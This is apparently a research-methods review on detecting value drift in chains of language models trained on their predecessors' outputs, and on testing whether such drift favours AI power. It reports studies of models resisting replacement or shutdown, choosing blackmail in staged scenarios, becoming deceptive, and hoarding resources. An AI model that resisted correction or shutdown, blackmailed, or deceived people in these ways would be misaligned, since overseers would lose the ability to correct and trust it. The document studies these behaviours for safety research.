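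The variation in drift rates, w, is harder to estimate because estimating it requires several complete chains. If the extra spread in the earlier six-chain example is real, w is about 0.9 there.

A short simulation can check the plan. For each simulated chain, it draws a drift rate from a distribution with mean d and standard deviation w, adds T random steps, and adds measurement error to the first and last scores. It then runs the planned t test on K chains and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. With the numbers above, the test should detect the drift in about 77% of repetitions with 16 chains and about 82% with 18. With d set to zero, about 5% of repetitions should give a significant result. The team can then add features that the formula leaves out, such as the ends of the scale, a return to the base model or a shared starting score, and see how much the detection and false positive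 rates change.

### What published designs can support

The table shows the smallest drift that a t test would detect with 80% power. The last column is based on ten generations and the noise in the worked example, where the average change per generation has a standard deviation of 1.39 points across chains.

| Independent chains | Smallest drift, in standard deviations between chains | Smallest drift, in points per generation |
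|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5 | 16 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Two chains can detect only a very large effect. A drift of 16 points per generation would pass the end of a 100-point scale before the seventh generation. The style change in Liu and Han's two runs, at roughly 14 standard deviations, was large enough to detect, but few people would expect a disposition such as resistance to correction to change so uniformly.

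The three owl chains in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* show that a preference can survive ten generations of number lists, which one chain could have shown. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers hand-picked two of the three first models and say that their decay rates don't describe a randomly drawn first model. The filter removed nearly all the data from two of their eight first models. The 95% interval for the share of such failures runs from 3% to 65%, so a typical chain might well behave differently.

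Guo and colleagues ran five seeds per condition, which was plenty for the changes they studied. The share of regular verb forms rose from 0.62 to between 0.85 and 0.89 in all five chains. Five seeds could have been too few for a subtler change. They acknowledge that with five seeds, their bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the results, contain the true value only about 81% to 83% of the time instead of the nominal 95%. An interval based on the t distribution is usually safer with so few chains.

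Ten repeats give a rough estimate of how often amplification happens. Roe and colleagues saw it in none of ten repeats for one luck setting, but the true rate could have been as high as 26%. They saw it in five of ten repeats for a sycophancy setting, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Both estimates apply only to the first model they reused.

Their 15-point threshold for amplification was not designed to detect slow drift. A steady rise of half a point per cycle adds up to only 10 points over 20 cycles, so the rule would miss it in a chain with little noise. In noisy chains, the rule can also flag chains that have no drift, because it uses the highest score from any late cycle. If scores follow a random walk with steps of 4 points, about a third of driftless chains will cross the threshold within 20 cycles, compared with about half of chains that drift upward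 by half a point per cycle. Averaging the total change across chains would be much more informative, and 36 chains of 20 cycles would give 80% power to detect this drift.

A study with eighteen chains of ten generations is feasible, because it needs only 180 trained models plus the chains' first models. Roe and colleagues evaluated more than 1,000 models, but they spread that total over many traits, models and settings, which suited their question of whether amplification ever occurs.

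### Making a null result informative

A non-significant result may mean that there is no drift or that the study was too small to detect it. Reporting an interval for the drift rate distinguishes these cases. Suppose 18 chains of ten generations drift by an average of 0.1 points per generation, with the same noise as before. The 95% interval is −0.59 to 0.79, so the study rules out an upward drift of 0.8 points or more per generation. Five chains with the same average would give an interval of −1.6 to 1.8, which is compatible with a rise of 18 points over ten generations.

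*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) compares two settings of a training method with three seeds each and reports a null result. At one training budget, the better setting differed from seed to seed, but the interval for the difference ruled out an improvement of more than 0.0049 in the model's loss, the error that training minimises.

In an equivalence test, the team chooses a margin in advance, such as 1 point per generation, and concludes that any drift is smaller than this if the 90% interval lies entirely between −1 and +1. This is the same as running a one-sided test at the 5% level against each limit. In the example, the 90% interval is −0.47 to 0.67, so the chains pass with a margin of 1 point but fail with a margin of 0.5. If the true drift is zero, a study needs about 18 chains for an 80% chance of passing with the wider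 margin and about 68 with the narrower one.

The margin should depend on how much total change would matter over the expected number of generations. If drift is constant, a developer who could tolerate a rise of 10 points over 20 generations needs a margin of half a point per generation. Developers should set the margin before seeing the interval, since any interval would pass with a wide enough margin.

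### Spending a limited budget

Comparisons across several fine-tuning seeds are rare because repeated training is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 combinations of model and dataset, but its error bars cover variation in the test data and not the full variation between fine-tuning runs. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), one set of experiments used three to five seeds per size for models of up to 64 million parameters, but only one to three for models of 163 million and 431 million. That paper counts each training run as one replicate and treats the checkpoints saved during a run as repeated measurements of it. A study of value drift should likewise count each chain as one replicate and treat its generations as repeated measurements.

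Smaller models make it practical to run many chains. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) ran most of its chains with a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, for 12 generations with five seeds. It compared the loss in these chains with the loss expected from chance alone, then repeated important conditions with neural networks. A pretrained network with 125 million parameters lost more than expected from chance at the first copy and less afterwards, so the pattern in the simplest models did not carry over exactly.

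Simulated chains can also show how much variation to expect around a few real ones. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) followed three chains of models that copied themselves with mutations. In one chain, models were selected for skill at a simple game. The researchers also ran 30 simulations of the same selection process without a language model. After 25 steps, the real chain scored 0.875 and the simulations 0.89, which suggests that the language model neither helped nor hindered adaptation much. However, the study can't measure how much real chains vary under this selection process because it ran only one.

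For dispositions, a sensible plan is to use many chains of small models to find which procedures cause drift and in which direction, then test one prediction in a larger model. Because the prediction fixes the direction in advance, a one-sided test is justified, which lowers the number of chains needed in the worked example from 18 to 14. If the team can't run that many chains with the larger model, it should report the interval and avoid calling the result a replication failure.

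Adding chains only until the result becomes significant may save money, but it produces too many false positives. A team that tests after every five chains, up to 25, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will report drift in about 14% of studies where none exists. Requiring p below 0.016 at each of the five tests lowers this to about 5%. The team can also re-estimate the noise partway through and change the number of chains accordingly, as long as it does so without looking at the average drift.

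The plan also needs a rule for chains that fail. In one condition of *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, one of the three runs diverged, leaving two usable seeds. In a drift study, the chains that become incoherent may be the ones that drifted furthest, so excluding them could hide the effect. A team could decide in advance to give each failed chain the score from its last coherent generation, and to report the result with and without those chains.

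## Testing whether drift favours AI power and autonomy

A study with enough chains can show that resistance to correction rises from generation to generation, but that alone wouldn't show a drift toward AI power, because the models might be becoming more resistant to change of any kind. Testing the hypothesis requires comparisons that distinguish a preference for power from other traits, and that show whether the drift happens because it benefits the model or for some other reason.

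### Why power-seeking might outlast other traits

The forum post *Value drift threat models* describes a hypothetical, highly capable AI with a thousand separate drives, one of which is care for humans. The AI builds a successor, which builds another, and each passes on only some of its drives. The environment keeps rewarding the drives to seek power and build tools because they help almost any agent, but it doesn't reinforce care for humans in the same way. Each successor understands that care a little differently, and once the AI is powerful enough, nothing outside it corrects the change. Over many successions, care for humans can be lost while the drives to seek power and build tools persist.

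The post concedes that its examples may never come about and that an AI might notice this process and stop it. The argument also depends on the environment rewarding power, whereas today people largely decide which models get successors. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich raise this objection to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Selection that people direct, like dog breeding, need not favour selfish traits. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that a deployed model's deceptions don't affect whether it is propagated, so nothing selects for self-serving ones.

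Boudry accepts that uncontrolled replication could eventually produce self-preservation. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, agree and argue for precaution even though it is uncertain how close that danger is. In a chain experiment, researchers can vary the rule for what gets passed on, but they can't determine how close the danger is.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider a different argument, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. On this view, an aligned model is in a very specific state, so enough random modifications should push it out of that state. Developers can select against visible misalignment, but models may then drift into forms of misalignment that developers' tests don't detect.

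Clymer and his co-authors also give the best objection to the hypothesis. Like alignment, misalignment that escapes every test is a very specific state, so random changes should destroy it as well. The hypothesis needs an asymmetry, for instance that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, and nobody has tested this. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current models. A commenter on their post expects that breaking a model's fine-tuning would mostly return it to its base model's behaviour, which might be incoherent but would probably not include misaligned goals.

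### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis combines three claims: chains drift in some direction, that direction is toward AI power, and they drift that way because the model shaping its successor gains from it. Control chains test the first claim. Comparing power with other traits, and AI control with human control, tests the second. Testing the third requires changing who gains while keeping everything else the same.

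Selection for one trait can change another, so the cause of drift is easy to get wrong. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of 20 Claude agents solve arithmetic problems. The agents differed only in their system prompts, and rewritten copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced those of bankrupt agents. When the market charged for every token of output, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. This happened because short answers were cheaper and more often wrong, even though the market didn't reward wrong answers. Similarly, a judge that rewards persistence could increase resistance to shutdown even though no model gains from resisting.

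Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a condition that removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in that condition, compared with 37% to 94% when the market penalised errors. The rise under random removal was not statistically significant with ten runs, but rewriting alone could account for up to half of the improvement that might otherwise be attributed to the market.

### What existing experiments have measured

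A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained repeated chains of models and measured shutdown resistance, resource-seeking or a preference for AI autonomy in each generation. None of the seven traits Roe and colleagues studied concerned power.

The closest test that changed models' weights is a small one by Clymer and colleagues, who measured self-preservation in email scenarios as they fine-tuned models. They saw little drift in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell. They call the results mixed and inconclusive. In one scenario, self-preservation is also hard to distinguish from loyalty to the developer. The model has to help its developer lobby against a law requiring off-switches for AI, and it can give either an honest assessment or misleading arguments. The misleading arguments would protect the AI's freedom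 to operate, but they would also help the developer.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) followed resource-keeping over many more rounds, but in models that inherit written principles instead of weights. A language model ran 100 farms that could give their beer to humans or invest it in expansion. Each round, 40 farms died and were replaced by offspring of the survivors, and farms that invested more were more likely to have offspring. New farms inherited their parent's principles, and all farms could revise theirs. In ten runs that began with a rule to give humans at least half of the beer, humans received 14% over 100 rounds. In the first set of simulations, adding rules against trading with selfish farms raised this to 27% at best, and the share still averaged about 6% over the last 20 rounds. A later set of rules kept the share higher for longer. Under those rules, farms gave beer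 away and refused to trade with outsiders only while farms like them formed a large enough majority.

The decline in giving is drift toward keeping resources, but the game's rules make such drift likely. A farm that keeps all its beer invests twice as much as one that gives half away. If 1% of farms did this, they would typically become the majority in about 15 rounds, even if no farm revised its principles. The main comparison has no condition that assigns vacant farms at random, so it can't show how much of the decline came from the revisions. Notes about seed yields also replaced some commitments to humans, which is a loss of altruism but not a preference for power.

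Without selection between competitors, stated values were more stable. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts in 54 runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained common themes, even in a run with more than 100 rewrites. This analysis covers the text of the prompts, not the models' behaviour.

Other experiments found harmful changes that don't amount to power-seeking. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models' general safety declined cumulatively as they trained on data they had generated. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that revised their strategies while competing became more deceptive, apparently because deceptive strategies transferred to new tasks better than honest ones. A power-related trait could spread for the same reason.

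*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired agents that update their own instructions, memory or tools with agents that don't, and attributed some privacy and guardrail failures to the updates. The pairing is useful, but the method searches for tasks on which the updating agent fails and its partner stays safe, so it can show that such failures happen but not which way agents drift on average.

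Results from a single generation can suggest the values a chain of models might start with, but they are not evidence of drift. For example, in *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents drafting laws wrote 49 clauses about self-modification, and 41 of them made it a right.

### Comparing power with matched traits

A fair test of persistence starts with opposite traits of equal strength. Suppose the base model resists human correction on 50% of the test prompts, perhaps because many of the corrections are partly mistaken. The team trains some first models to resist on 80% of the prompts and others on 20%, so both groups start 30 points from the base. It also starts some chains at the base. It then runs restarted chains for five generations. If training reproduces 80% of each gap, the two trained groups should end equally far from 50%.

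| What happens | Chains from 80 | Chains from 50 | Chains from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tendencies fade equally | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Resistance fades more slowly (90% retained) | 68 | 50 | 40 |
| A push of 2 points per generation toward resistance | 67 | 57 | 47 |

The chains that start at 80 end at almost the same score in the last two cases. Only the chains with other starting points show whether resistance lasts longer or something is pushing every chain toward that score.

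Even if resistance to correction lasts longer than acceptance, the reason may be unrelated to power. For example, arguing with a correction takes more words than accepting it, so the successor has more text to learn from. The team therefore needs a control pair with the same starting gaps, such as recommending that people rent or buy a home. Each trait should also be equally easy to learn and appear in the same share of the training answers, so if 20% of the prompts invite a correction, 20% should concern housing.

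The team can measure ease of learning as the number of examples, all from a source outside the chain, needed to move a base model by 30 points. It shouldn't match the traits on how well they pass from one chain model to the next, since that is the difference it wants to detect.

Training on one trait can also shift another. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures this with a matrix that pairs each teacher trait with each trait in the student's answers. The team should make a similar matrix after the first generation. If models that learn to resist correction also start recommending that people buy homes, then advice on home buying isn't an independent control.

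Comparing resistance with the control trait also helps when testing judges. A judge from the chain's own lineage may influence the chain more than an unrelated judge does, for reasons that have nothing to do with power. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a judge's hidden trait affects a student's behaviour only if the trait shows in the scores, favours outputs that move the student, accumulates during training and reaches the student's answers. Many traits could meet those conditions. If the effect is specific to power, the difference between related and unrelated judges should be larger for resistance than for the control trait.

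### Swapping who benefits

To test whether models favour AI control in particular, the team can write pairs of scenarios that differ only in who benefits. For example, someone has finished a task but still has access to the payroll server. The access might be useful later, and company rules don't mention it. The model is asked whether they should keep the access or hand it back. In one version they are "the AI assistant", and in the other "the junior analyst". The measure is the percentage of answers that recommend keeping control in the AI version minus the percentage in the human version. The table shows invented results.

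| | AI keeps control | Human keeps control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 50% | −10 |
| Generation 10, holding on more in general | 52% | 62% | −10 |
| Generation 10, favouring AI control | 52% | 50% | +2 |
| Generation 10, trusting humans less | 40% | 38% | +2 |

The initial gap doesn't matter much, since people may have good reasons to treat an analyst and an AI differently. To show drift toward AI power, the gap would have to grow and scores on the AI version would have to rise, because the gap also grows when models only become less trusting of humans.

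The design adapts a test from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* by Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026). They gave 23 models 1,000 invented cases and asked whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered every case once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model opposed the replacement in the first role and supported it in the second. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast.

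This rate needs a correction before a team uses it on chains, because a model that answers at random has a self-preservation rate of 25%. A chain that starts at 3.5% and becomes incoherent would therefore seem to drift toward self-preservation. Subtracting the share of cases in which the model votes against itself in both roles makes random answers average zero. A low rate can also reflect deference. In a comparison with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, including weaker ones.

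A model's response also depends on which AI would benefit. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its own successor in 89% of trials but endorsed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results. The scenarios should therefore vary whether the beneficiary is the model itself, its successor or an unrelated AI.

These scenarios measure what a model favours but don't show why its chain drifted. To test the cause, the team also has to vary who benefits during training. It can tell a judge either that the answers it picks will train "your own successor" or that they will train "the successor to another company's model", and keep the rest of the instructions the same.

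### A complete protocol

The protocol tests three hypotheses in a fixed order. The first is that a related judge that expects to train its own successor changes how often models recommend that an AI keep control, compared with random selection. The second is that the same judge widens the gap between the AI and human versions. The third is that this gap grows more when the judge expects to train its own successor than when it expects to train another company's.

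The judge arms use continued chains, in which a steady push accumulates across generations. Half of the chains start from a Qwen model and half from an OLMo model, and unchanged copies of these two models serve as judges. In every generation, each model writes six answers per prompt, and either the judge or a random draw picks two. The installed-trait arms use one model family and select answers at random.

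| Arm | Chains | Generations | Training runs, including first models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| Related judge, told "your own successor" | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| Related judge, told "another company's model" | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| Unrelated judge, told "another company's model" | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| Installed resistance to correction, restarted | 26 | 5 | 156 |
| Installed acceptance of correction, restarted | 26 | 5 | 156 |
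| Control trait, high start, restarted | 26 | 5 | 156 |
| Control trait, low start, restarted | 26 | 5 | 156 |
| No installed trait, restarted | 26 | 5 | 130 |
| Total | 258 | | 2,034 |

If the gap is as noisy as the score in the earlier sample-size example, 32 chains per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point per generation. With the same noise, 26 chains per installed trait give about the same chance of distinguishing 80% retention from 90%. A pilot should check the noise first. A team with half the budget could run only the first three arms, which take 960 training runs and still test all three hypotheses.

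The primary score is the gap between the AI and human versions, averaged over at least 100 scenarios that never appear in training. A second score should measure actions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to insert shutdown requests into existing records of AI agents at work, so a team can make new tests from any benchmark instead of reusing scenarios that may have leaked into training data. The team also needs to check whether each generation recognises when it is being tested.

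A chain stops when a model fails more than 10% of a set of harmless instructions, and the chain's last coherent score counts as its final one. Measuring how varied the wording is would not be enough to detect such failures, because two small Qwen models in *Break Step* still scored as diverse when they degenerated into word lists and switched languages. If more than a quarter of the chains in any arm stop early, the team treats comparisons with that arm as inconclusive.

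The planned analysis uses two-sided t tests that account for the two model families to compare the chains' total change between arms. The team tests the three hypotheses in order, each at the 5% level, and stops at the first result that isn't significant, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. If each test has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed may be only a little above half, so establishing the whole hypothesis could take more chains.

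In a secondary test of the installed traits, the team adds each pair's final distances from the base score, counting distances below the base as negative. The sum is zero if both tendencies fade equally. The team then compares the correction pair's sum with the control pair's.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| No change in any arm, with narrow intervals | Counts against drift of a size that matters in this procedure |
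| The same change in every arm, including random selection | Sampling or training causes the drift, not the judges |
| AI and human versions rise together | Models hold on to control more in general, which counts against a drift toward AI power |
| The gap widens and the AI version rises, whatever the judge expects to train | Drift toward AI power, but no evidence that a gain to the judge's lineage causes it |
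| The gap widens more when the judge expects to train its own successor | Supports the full hypothesis if the AI version also rises |
| Related judges widen the gap more than unrelated ones, but what they expect to train makes no difference | Familiar wording or hidden signals are likelier causes than a gain to the judge |
| The gap shrinks | Drift toward human control, which contradicts the hypothesis |
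| Resistance fades as fast as acceptance, or faster, relative to the control pair | Counts against the claim that power-related traits last longer |
| Answers change but responses to shutdown requests don't | The drift may affect only what models say |

If the judge's expectations make no difference, the judge may not have believed what it was told, or may be too small a model to connect its choices with a successor. A difference would also be ambiguous, because the words "your own successor" might prompt a judge to act like an AI in a story. Clymer and colleagues note that most misalignment they have seen resembles either a character from the training data or behaviour that training rewarded. To check this, the team could tell another group of judges to choose as a fictional AI that wants its successors to obey people. If those judges narrow the gap just as much, the judges are probably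 following a role, and the drift depends on which role the instructions suggest.

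## Judging drift in released model families

Most people can't run a protocol like this on the models they use and can only compare one release with the next, such as GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. Nobody assigned these models to conditions at random, and each exists only once, so a careful comparison can show that behaviour changed but seldom that the older model's influence caused the change.

### What else changes between releases

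A developer may train a new release on answers that its predecessor wrote or graded. The developer also collects new human data, changes the reward signal, picks a different model size, revises the safety training and writes a new system prompt. Any of these could shift a disposition. The newer model may not have learned from the older one, in which case the two releases don't form a chain.

Mixing model sizes can create an apparent trend. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 one-word tasks, such as "Name a tree", and measured how unusual their answers were. Within six commercial families, answers became more conventional with each release (a correlation of −0.27, p = 0.042). But the release order mixed small models with flagships. When Parikh compared small models only with small models and flagships only with flagships, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (p = 0.42).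 The trend was significant again without Claude, whose recent releases had partly reversed it, but Parikh chose that exclusion after seeing the data.

Models with the same base can also differ a lot. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base, yet v3.2's typical answer was only about a third as common among other models' answers as v3-0324's was. Default settings matter too, because in 25 models that let users switch off step-by-step reasoning, answers were clearly less conventional with it off.

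An outsider can at least test whether the system prompt explains a difference between versions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive models review the same research papers under several prompts. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changing the prompt moved a model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions ranged from 43 to 79 points. The prompt therefore doesn't explain the gap, but many differences in training still could.

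### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several releases. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. With GPT-5.4, the company noticed a bigger rise and found that the words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

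This concentration makes a general trend in internet language an unlikely explanation. It doesn't show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher on average. This is the best evidence for the cause because it identifies a selection pressure toward the habit. The percentage measures how consistently the reward favoured creature words, though not how strongly.

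The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. That is plausible, but another change in training could have raised both rates. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this directly.

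Outside experiments show that such transfer can happen but isn't automatic. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models to mention goblins under different system prompts. When they trained with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. With some other training prompts, it stayed mostly limited to the prompt used in training. They trained on supervised examples, whereas OpenAI's models learned the habit through reinforcement learning.

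OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the model's answers mentioning goblins became supervised training data, which made it more likely to mention them. This is mostly inference. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. Measuring what the reused answers contributed would require training versions of GPT-5.5 with and without them.

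The case also shows how deployment can hide a disposition. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but that drop is weak evidence about the model's weights. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported that when GPT-5.5 arrived in the coding app Codex, its system prompt included an instruction never to mention goblins, trolls or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Anyone who tested the model only through Codex would have underestimated its tendency to bring them up.

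### Traits that Gemini models pass to their students

A developer can go further by changing the teacher and training again. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* first narrowed down which training stage was responsible for the models' safety traits by applying only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models scored much like the finished models on most of the safety tests, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main source of the traits those tests measure.

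In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and sometimes chose blackmail in a contrived workplace scenario. The researchers trained its pretrained version on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open model without these traits, keeping the prompts fixed and varying the source of the answers.

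When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student expressed doubt about the date and resorted to blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's original training data or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Distress fell when the prompts changed but hardly depended on the teacher. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for the transfer of the first two traits, because the teacher and student had different initial weights.

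The researchers then tried to remove the traits by changing a small part of the data. Blackmail disappeared when they replaced Gemini's answers to the 540 prompts that had led to role-play with Olmo's, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. They got the same results for date confusion using the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date. They think deletion leaves the student without guidance for such situations, so it draws on related behaviour in the remaining answers. Replacement is also a stronger intervention because it supplies examples of a different behaviour.

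A replication with open models found the same contrast. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which chose blackmail in nearly every test, answered 20,000 prompts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super was then trained on the answers. The role-play prompts made up 4% of the data.

| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None from Gemma | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, with role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
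| Gemma's answers, with role-play prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

The replication also tested political censorship. A small Llama model was trained on answers from Qwen3.5-9B after a filter had removed everything related to sensitive Chinese topics. The Llama model still denied about 35% of documented facts on those topics, up from 1% before training. The filter had little to remove, because only 4 of the 20,000 examples touched on the subject. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model cut the denials to about 5%.

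If a developer deletes the predecessor's suspicious answers and the trait survives, the predecessor may still be its source.

Both studies cover a single step from teacher to student, with no third model trained on the student's answers, so they can't show whether a trait would grow or fade along a chain. The size of the trait after one step is also a poor guide to later steps. Google DeepMind's students generally chose blackmail more often than their teachers, while Nemotron chose it much less often than Gemma.

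### *The Moving Target*

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three releases from each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They gave every release the same five tests of truthfulness, bias and safety, with 200 questions per test and three versions of the prompt. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 points from one release to the next.

If nothing had changed between releases, the scores would still have differed by an estimated 2.22 points on average. This estimate comes from simulating scores from each family's combined rate of correct answers across its three releases. The real changes were 3.6 times as large. However, the simulation covers only chance variation in the answers, not variation between training runs, so the result doesn't rule out random drift.

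The main measure also does not show direction, since it ignores whether a score rose or fell. The published scores allow a rough check of direction, using each family's total change in percentage points from its first release to its third.

| Test | Yi | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +9.0 | −17.8 | −0.8 | −15.1 |
| BBQ (social bias) | +22.7 | +2.3 | +11.6 | +33.3 |
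| ToxiGen (toxic statements) | +22.5 | −9.6 | +1.3 | +7.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | −4.6 | +4.0 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| XSTest (which requests to refuse) | +23.1 | −10.5 | −2.9 | +12.8 |

Fan and colleagues report that truthfulness fell by 3.10 points per release, with a 95% interval from −4.50 to −1.73. That interval, too, reflects only chance variation in the answers. If each family counts as one observation, the fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.40), because truthfulness dropped sharply in two families, barely changed in one and rose in one. Only BBQ scores moved in the same direction in all four families, and a t test on them gives p = 0.08. BBQ also rewards correct answers, so a more capable model could score higher without a change in its values.

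The families aren't clean series either. Yi's last step only moves from a 6-billion-parameter model to a 9-billion-parameter one released at the same time. Fan and colleagues treat the direction of change as exploratory. Their firm conclusion is that nobody should assume a safety score for one release still holds for the next.

### What a developer can do that an outsider can't

A developer can keep every old model and grader running, but outsiders often lose access to them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) could compare two releases of Grok only because conversations with the earlier one, which is no longer available, had been saved. Saved answers can be rescored, but a new test requires the old model. Old graders matter just as much, given how differently Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 judged the same papers.

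The developer can also record which model wrote each training example, under which system prompt, which judge or reward selected it, and which filters it passed. OpenAI could find suspicious examples by searching for "goblin". A tendency to resist correction has no such keyword, so investigators would have to use these records to trace the examples behind it.

With those records, a developer can train matched branches from the same base model, using the same prompts, human data and number of training steps. Some branches train on the predecessor's answers and others on replacements from people or unrelated models. At least two replacement sources are advisable, since each introduces its own traits. To test the predecessor's influence as a judge, the developer would keep the candidate answers and replace the predecessor's choices among them with random ones.

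Each kind of branch needs several random seeds. With the earlier example's step noise of 4 points and measurement error of 2, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 14 models of each kind. Training that many is practical only with small models, which may not pick up some traits. In the open replication, for example, blackmail passed to the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron but not to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. A developer should check important results with at least one pair of larger branches.

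One set of branches measures the predecessor's effect on only one release. Repeating the comparison for later releases would show whether the effect stays in the same direction, which is closer to measuring directional drift.

### A checklist for outsiders

Someone reading a claim that values drifted between two releases can check the following points.

1. Did the newer model learn from the older one? The developer's documentation may say. If not, *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) offers a test based on the grammatical patterns that students pick up from their teachers. A match would suggest where the training data came from, but not that the disposition came with it.
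2. Do the models match in size, price tier, system prompt and reasoning setting? Even a good match leaves other differences. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compares Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 at 27 billion parameters each, but calls the comparison descriptive because several stages of training had changed.
3. Which exact model did the researchers test, and when? Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, describe how Xiaomi replaced a model in September 2026 without changing the name that developers use to access it. They recommend recording the exact version, time, prompts and settings.
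4. How much does an unchanged model differ from itself? Kaplan cites a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. A claim without such a figure is hard to judge.
5. Would other endpoints reverse the trend? In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a score for political consistency rises from 47.2% in GPT-4.1 to 57.2% in GPT-5.5. Starting from GPT-5, which scored 64.7%, it falls.
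6. How many independent changes of version support the claim? Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, found that newer models scored lower on sycophancy and similar traits in 26 of 30 comparisons, which looks overwhelming (p = 0.00003). But the 30 comparisons come from only four changes of version, some of which also switch between model tiers. Even if all four pointed the same way, a sign test would give p = 0.125.
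7. Did anyone vary the predecessor's data while holding the rest of training fixed? Without that, the comparison can establish a change in behaviour but not that the older model caused it.
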